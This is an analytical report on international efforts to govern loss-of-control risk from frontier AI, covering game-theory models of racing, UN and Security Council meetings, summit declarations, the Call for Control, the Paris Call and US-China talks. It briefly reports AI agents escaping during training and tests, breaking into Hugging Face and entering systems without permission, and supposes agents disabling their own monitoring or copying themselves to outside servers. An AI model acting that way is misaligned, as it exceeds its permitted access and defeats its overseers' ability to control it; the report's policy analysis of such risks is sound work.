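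The game simplifies the real situation to two equal players who move once. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, though a government may think mainly of the next election and a company of its investors. It also assumes that restraint is perfectly safe and leaves out middle courses, such as continuing with more care. More players would probably make restraint harder. Repeated rounds could make it easier, because a state that cheats in one round can expect its rival to race in the next. But that threat works only if the rival can detect the cheating, and Abraham and colleagues add that it is weaker when AGI could arrive in the next round and end the game.

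The assumption that p is the same whether one state races or both do also matters. Roussel and colleagues drop it in a preprint. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses might still develop the technology first and safely. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, the model makes mutual restraint stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. They also find a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think governments' present perceptions leave limited room for a moratorium, though more than there was a few years ago.

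### Pledges, national laws and shared standards

In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge doesn't change the payoffs, so a state that would gain by racing still would after signing. Competition also weakens domestic rules. According to Rendall and colleagues, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that it would mean losing ground to competitors. A company can make the same argument about its rivals.

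In this game, a higher p weakens the case that the agreement must be legally binding. This is awkward for treaty advocates, most of whom think p is well above 0.08. At such values, each state wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that a treaty would then not strictly need enforcement, and that verification and assurance are the hard part. A political commitment with good inspections could provide both.

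Legal force would still add something, because a treaty binds later governments unless they withdraw. Katzke and Futerman call a public promise a relatively weak commitment device, because a state that breaks it mainly risks its credibility. A binding treaty is therefore most useful to governments that trust each other's current leaders but not their successors.

The main alternative, strong national regulation with shared standards, has a good case. The few countries that host frontier developers could each pass a law much faster than a hundred states can agree on a treaty. A regulator can order a company to isolate and monitor its AI agents better, whatever its foreign rivals are doing. Developers also have their own reason to comply, because containing their agents properly helps them avoid a scandal.

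In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, listed what such laws might contain. His *Statement* (2026) calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The last measure gives a national law some reach abroad, since a developer that wants customers in a country must meet its rules wherever the developer trains its models. In the same week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, both of which states and companies could arrange without a treaty. Aguirre also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, however, so he does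 not treat national law as a substitute for international limits.

National regulation with shared standards may well be enough for incidents that people can contain, but it is less convincing as a safeguard against an irreversible loss of control. Exclusion from foreign markets puts little pressure on a military project, or on a company that can survive on sales in its home market. The phrase "every country must" describes a coordinated policy but not what would make every country follow it. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

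Partial safety can also leave both states worse off. Suppose national rules cut p from 0.10 to 0.05. If the two states had trusted each other enough to hold back, the safer technology puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma, and each may fall from 3 to −0.05. If they were racing anyway, the rules raise each state's payoff from −1.1 to −0.05. The states may well be racing already, so this is no reason to refuse safety rules, but it does suggest that regulation and an agreement on restraint work better together than either does alone.

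Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops. A major advantage of this strategy is that it doesn't need anyone else's consent. But it helps most with dangers that a country can survive, and an irreversible loss of control might not be one of them.

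### Whether an agreement would do more good than harm

States could keep an agreement only if they could detect and penalize cheating. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, who thinks compliance would be "near-impossible to enforce". Even if he is wrong and states comply, the agreement could still be a bad one.

A long pause could deprive the world of large benefits. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that continued scaling would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If so, people would die during the pause from diseases that AI could have helped cure. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that reaching superintelligence quickly might let an ageing leader live almost without limit. Such a leader might value winning at far more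 than 5, which raises the threshold for restraint.

An agreement would postpone these benefits, whereas a loss of control could end them for good. How much the agreement would postpone also depends on how much it forbids. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, in which case a ban would sacrifice little. That now looks too optimistic, since the companies at the frontier sell general-purpose models to the public and use the proceeds and the same kinds of chips to build the next ones. A rule narrow enough to leave medicine and software alone might miss the dangerous work, while a broader one would delay real benefits in those fields.

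The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). A treaty that bound China would address the last objection but not the worry about bureaucracies, which is part of a larger fear that an agreement would concentrate power. Somebody would have to inspect the data centres and decide who may train which models. Some proposals go further and give advanced AI research to a single international body, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Whoever controlled that body would control the most powerful technology in the world, and a government that captured the body could become very hard to remove.

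Katzke and Futerman reply that racing also concentrates power. A system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country, making a coup much more likely to succeed. A race would also push the work into secrecy, where parliaments and courts could do little to restrain it. This is a strong defence of a treaty that bans superintelligence for everyone, since inspectors who could stop a training run would not control a superintelligence themselves. It is a much weaker defence of a treaty that reserves the technology for one authorised project. That project might be better supervised than a secret national one, but anyone who seized it would gain the same advantage.

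The remaining fear is that a freeze would favour the leader. If states stop training larger models, the country with the best models keeps its advantage, and those behind may see the safety argument as an excuse. Suppose that in the game, mutual restraint is worth 4 to the leader and 2 to the laggard, instead of 3 to each. The leader then prefers restraint to racing alone once p exceeds 0.04, but the laggard only once p exceeds 0.12. Between those values, the leader sincerely wants an agreement but the laggard does not, even if they agree about the danger.

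The leader could close this gap by sharing benefits such as access to its models, medical discoveries or chips for permitted uses. If the transfer moved one unit of value to the laggard, both thresholds would return to 0.08. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also puts states that stay out at a disadvantage. They may not do AI work that is acceptable only under international supervision, or own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This would give a laggard a strong reason to join, though it might feel it had little choice.

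## Where states discuss frontier AI and what they have agreed

As of December 2026, no treaty obliges any state to prevent a loss of control over AI, though governments have discussed the danger in several forums with different powers. The UN General Assembly can debate and make recommendations, while the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. Summits and the G7 produce pledges, and a network of government institutes compares testing methods. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, wrote the first treaty on AI, but designed it to address other dangers.

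### The General Assembly and its two new bodies

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats. Many speakers in the debate discussed who benefits from AI and who is responsible for the harm it does, so the 128 statements were not all about loss of control.

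The Assembly set up two bodies for AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose brief on loss of control supplied one of the two definitions discussed earlier. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of a UN press release, says that the Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Under the resolution, the Panel's findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel can therefore warn that safeguards are falling behind, as it did in its preliminary report last summer, but it is not supposed to recommend a treaty.

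The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue gives small states an equal seat, which the G7 and most AI summits do not, but it has no power to make decisions.

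Governments, companies, researchers and civic groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations for Geneva. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire AI and the skills to manage it. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for advocates of a treaty on loss of control, since only governments could sign one.

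The speeches in Geneva showed a similar split. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Many delegations asked for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace and security. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred throughout, and it is one benefit that leading states could offer in return for restraint.

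Guterres pointed out another gap. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but he told the delegates that the same models and chips had already moved onto the battlefield, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Autonomous weapons have their own talks elsewhere in the UN.

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the session, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The results were more modest. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for adaptive rules, a narrower digital divide and practical steps in place of abstract ethics. Tammsaar said the risks were very real but governments should not stop innovation.

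Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said at another UN conference in Geneva that week that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). After the Dialogue opened, she had argued that governments need not wait for all 193, because coalitions from several regions had moved climate and human rights policy forward before everyone agreed. Finland and Norway tried this approach on frontier AI eleven weeks later.

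### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea's president chaired a third in September 2025, at which Bengio was due to speak (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That debate covered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and inequality between countries. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members differed on whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules.

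France called the September 2026 meeting, the first to deal specifically with safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI was a matter for a body concerned with peace and security because it spreads dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. This argument concerns misuse and would not by itself bring a runaway system within the Council's remit. Barrot also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when the international community had to regulate the atom to gain its benefits and avoid the worst.

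The Council heard from Bengio and three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each wanted.

All four asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared mechanism for reporting incidents. Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying them, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. Amodei proposed that states be notified of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, went furthest and suggested that developers should have to share the full record of what an agent did.

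Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models, and Amodei listed loss of control among the things to test for. Amodei also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as one against AI-made biological weapons. Bengio called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI, which would let a government refuse to permit a system as well as hear about its failures.

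The speakers disagreed about the danger. Bengio told the Council it faced "an unprecedented threat", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Delangue thought the greatest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and the rest. He warned against science-fiction imagery and recommended open-source tools. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American ones had more restrictions. That experience supports his argument, and a treaty that kept capable models in a few hands would worry him for that reason.

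The Council's members disagreed in familiar ways. Barrot wanted an international framework, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that public safety could not be left to technology companies. The American representative rejected a global regulator, while China's representative called for stronger rules and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

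Press accounts of the meeting describe speeches but no resolution or joint statement. In Xinhua's report of their remarks, none of the four guests asked the Council to use its power to bind all UN members. Such a request would have failed that day, since both leading AI powers hold a veto. But the meeting put loss of control on the agenda of the UN's most powerful body, and the Paris Call cited it seven weeks later as groundwork for its own text.

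### The summits, the G7 and the G20

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries signed a declaration there that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories included the two leading powers, the United States and China, but the declaration does not require any signatory to act on the danger.

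The pledges became more specific at Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to each define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. In a separate statement, ministers from the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States but not China, named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible severe risk and agreed to work on common thresholds.

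The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. Its hosts turned the discussion towards investment, access and sustainability. China signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, Britain partly because it found too little in the text about national security. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the hosts again stressed access and economic benefits, and both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. Over these years, more countries attended the summits but discussion of losing control of AI declined, so the summits are unlikely to lead to a treaty conference unless the Swiss hosts change the focus.

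The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is small enough to agree on detail, but China is not a member. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks that include models copying themselves or training other models. The leaders met at Evian in 2026 under France's presidency, and the signatories of the Paris Call list an AI meeting there among the efforts they build on.

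The G20 includes both the United States and China and accounts for most of the world's economy. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Miliband told the Security Council that AI would be central to it. Like the G7, the G20 issues political commitments by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep loss of control out of the text.

### The network of institutes

Several governments have set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed a network of these bodies. China did not join. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

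The network's members run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results match. They often don't, because a model's score depends on the tools it has, the number of attempts it gets and how the tester words the task. A rule that applied above a capability threshold would be unworkable if American testers placed a model below the threshold and French testers placed it above. The network cannot order a developer to submit a model for testing or withhold one from release, but it is working on methods that a treaty would need.

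Countries are also making bilateral arrangements. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore how their institutes could work more closely on testing and on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control at the UN on 21 September 2026. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long. Its signatories observe that capable systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and they state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The text does not use the phrase "loss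 of control", but the concern is plainly the same.

Three requests follow, each to a different group. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and look into founding an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together once a model passes certain capability thresholds.

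The first request, for a rule that requires tests before deployment, would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They did so during training and tests, before OpenAI had deployed them. Such a rule could even lead to more tests of that kind, so it would need a companion rule on how developers contain a model while they train and test it.

The proposed institution might do less than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre likened the two. The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear material themselves, under agreements that oblige states to let them in. The proposed institution could "enable" verification, which might only mean publishing methods for others to use.

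The signatories also leave unclear what would happen when a model reached a capability threshold. Suppose states set the threshold at a model's ability to copy itself to outside servers without help. The institution would call governments to a meeting after learning that a model had this ability, but the signatories don't say who would test for it, whether a developer would have to report the result, or whether work on the model would stop while the governments talked. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories set no technical thresholds and leave all such details to later negotiation.

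These gaps are probably deliberate. A vague text is easier to sign quickly, and the leaders signed this one within three months of the summer's incidents. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he also spoke of the need to keep finding ways to involve more countries. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word.

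The number of supporters depends on the date and the counting method. The list of 21 September has 22 names, but both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, so it covers 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later The Straits Times also counted 20 countries, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list. Of these, France is the most easily mistaken for a supporter, because it argued for international rules at the Security Council two days later and cited the Call with approval in November. The list remains open, so any statement that a country has or has not joined needs a date.

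The first signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Their regional spread is wide for a text on frontier AI, but few of these countries host a company that builds the most capable models.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that people are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on meanwhile. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison and their firms with fines in the billions. This is good advice for incidents like those of 2026, since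 the companies behind most of them are under American jurisdiction. But the countries that signed the Call mostly cannot prosecute an American executive for a failure in California, which helps explain why they want an institution.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency uses that name (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), while the Dutch government published the text as a declaration (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

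In the Paris Call, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse and on risks "arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and keep them in a shared public collection.

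Developers make the most concrete promise, committing to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or in use only inside the company. Because the promise covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, it closes the gap in the Call for Control. But it is limited to operations the developer controls. A developer that has published its model weights cannot switch off other people's copies, and may also be unable to shut down a copy that an agent has made on a stranger's server.

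The promise also covers having a shutdown mechanism, but not using it in any particular situation. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents as soon as it looked, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first. A shutdown mechanism is of little use without monitoring and quick reports from outsiders, and the language on these is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of reporting serious "AI control incidents" and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but no one has to report anything within a given time. If the Paris Call had been in effect in June, OpenAI could still have told Australia about the intrusion as late as it did.

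Other parts address problems that a later treaty would face. Governments recognise that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. They promise confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a published model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise nothing specific about it.

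The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no penalties. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk, which ministers at Seoul had agreed to work on two and a half years earlier. CeSIA has a stake in this, since in 2025 it helped organise an appeal for governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Its criticism is nonetheless accurate, because a developer could keep every promise in the Paris Call and continue training a model that its own evaluators considered dangerous.

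A defender of the text could reply that it brings together parties that a treaty could not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, accepting that they should follow safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. A parliament that later writes such a standard into law can cite their signatures.

Counts of these signatures differ as well. On 10 November the Dutch government listed nine companies and nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc, writing the same day, counted six states and ten companies. Her count omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Five of the nine states had also been on the first list for the Call for Control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not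 sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a legally binding treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe could sign if they had helped draft it. The United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. China did not take part in the drafting, so it can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

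The convention cannot enter into force until five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after the signing ceremony, none had done so. The United States has signed, but its signature alone does not bind it to the convention's rules.

A party must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess and reduce risks to these throughout a system's life, give people a way to complain, and set up effective oversight. Article 16 also requires it to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties are legally binding, but each party chooses how to meet them, and the conference of the parties that reviews the results cannot impose penalties.

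Several exclusions make the convention a poor tool against loss of control. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including frontier developers in most of their work, a party may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. A government that trained a frontier model for its intelligence services could therefore exempt the whole project.

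The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception might apply to an agent that breaks out of a test and reads private medical files, since that interferes with the human right to privacy. It probably would not apply to an agent that only disables its own monitoring. The convention is meant to protect people from what governments and companies do with AI, and extending it to systems that act on their own would take an amendment or a protocol, which is a further treaty attached to it.

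### The texts compared

The table covers the main texts that states have adopted or signed. Its information on the Call for Control is based on reports from 23 September 2026, and its information on the Paris Call is based on reports from 10 November.

| Instrument | Date | Legally binding? | Names loss of control? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | In substance: "unintended issues of control" | Joined | Joined |
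| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | No | In substance: evading human oversight | Joined | Did not join |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Opened September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | No | Signed, not ratified | Did not join |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | No | Did not join | Joined |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | No; it sets up the Panel and the Dialogue | No | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus |
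| Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | No | No | Joined | Joined |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | No | In substance: AI must stay under human control | Did not join | Did not join |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | No | Yes | Did not join | Did not join |

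## What the United States and China say and have agreed

The United States and China joined neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, and have dealt with the dangers of AI mostly between themselves. Their presidents met in May, September and November 2026, and in September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", citing President Trump's speech to the General Assembly. According to dpa-AFX, he argued that rapid progress is no reason to pause development or build new global governance structures. He accepted diplomacy on the subject, but said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed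 to drift towards global governance".

Trump has called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to the American broadcaster VOA. At the November summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, he said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

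Most of this language is directed against a global regulator, which a treaty between two or three powers would not have to create. Trump does not oppose all limits between great powers. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that he called for arms control talks with China and Russia at the September summit. But "anything to control or stifle" would also cover a limit agreed with China alone, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying that America is "not going to be putting on brakes". A treaty that only required the parties to report incidents would be much easier to reconcile with his statements than one that limited training.

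American documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). So when Kratsios rejects global control of superintelligence, he means today's chatbots and agents as well as the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence.

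This could complicate negotiations. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", and MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent its premature creation. Someone who used the administration's vocabulary could read either as a ban on all AI. Negotiators would have to define the forbidden systems by what they can do or how much computation went into them, rather than by name.

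### The Chinese position

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". He accused "certain major Powers", which dpa-AFX takes to mean the United States, of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly. He also asked countries to promote open-source AI and said large technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

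On arriving at the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", as The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports. The phrase was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023, so the incidents of 2026 did not prompt it. It does not specify what developers would have to do.

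Earlier that day, Trump had written about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too. He probably overstated the agreement, since Beijing keeps asking for more coordination, but Xi's sentence contains no request to slow down.

China's two themes are in tension. Nobody can recall published model weights, so no government can guarantee that every copy stays under human control. Fu could reply that open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. That is a fair answer if the danger is a cyberattack, but it helps much less if the danger is a system that nobody can stop once copies are running in many places.

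Beijing also wants a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its seat. At the conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships are not ratifications of a founding treaty, so they do not establish that the organisation exists in law. The organisation is also absent from Beijing's published list of outcomes from Xi's visit to Washington. It could become a useful forum for countries that want access to AI, but it would have no authority over American developers unless the United States joined, which Kratsios's remarks make very unlikely.

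### From Lima to Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment was easy to make, since neither country had announced any wish to let a machine decide. It also doesn't cover AI systems that might one day warn a president of incoming missiles. Yet two years later, it is still the only restriction on a use of AI that appears in both governments' written accounts of a summit.

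The American and Chinese accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 differ on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the following week that the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI. Based on his remarks, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue about governing it.

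Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Each government could tell its public about the part that mattered to it. The ambiguity did little harm on AI, because the dialogue Guo described appeared on both governments' lists in September. But for four months, anyone relying on the American document would not have known that the presidents had discussed AI.

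### The dialogue and the incident channel

Officials prepared the September agreement during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during the economic consultations just before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concentrated there on setting up the incident channel. The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also handling AI safety for now. They have access to both presidents, but a trade dispute could easily delay their work on AI.

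Each government published its own account of what the two countries agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, as The Korea Times quotes it, has nearly the same sentences with "SI" in place of "AI". The White House also wrote that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The White House text also describes the dialogue as already established and schedules the next exchange "by" November.

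These differences matter little in practice, but they show that the two governments did not sign a common text. Two press releases that give the same dialogue different names are also poor evidence that either government meant to bind itself legally, so the agreement is best understood as matching political commitments.

The Chinese list sets no limit on what either country may build or use, and neither does the passage on SI in the American document. These documents therefore don't support the claim that the summit produced "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

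The same article gives the most detailed account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control, though the phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include both.

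Nobody outside the two governments can yet say what the incident channel covers. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The position was, if anything, vaguer two months later, when the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other and called its scope and operation unclear.

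If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into a hospital database in Chengdu, the channel would help only if officials already knew whether such a case counts, who calls whom, how soon, and what they must reveal. The definition of a "control incident" that American agencies published in October could settle which cases count, but China has no part in it. Washington would also have to know about the escape, and developers have been slow to notice or report such cases. The channel would therefore need a domestic law in each country requiring developers to report incidents to their own government.

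A government may also prefer to keep quiet. If Washington told Beijing about an escaped agent, it would reveal something about what American models can do and invite blame. Beijing would face the same problem in telling Washington. Without a duty to report, each government can decide case by case whether warning the other is worth the disclosure and the blame.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit and three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control", according to an account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

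The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person in every decision, including where a drone flies next, while the narrower one would allow an officer to launch a thousand drones and leave them to choose their own targets.

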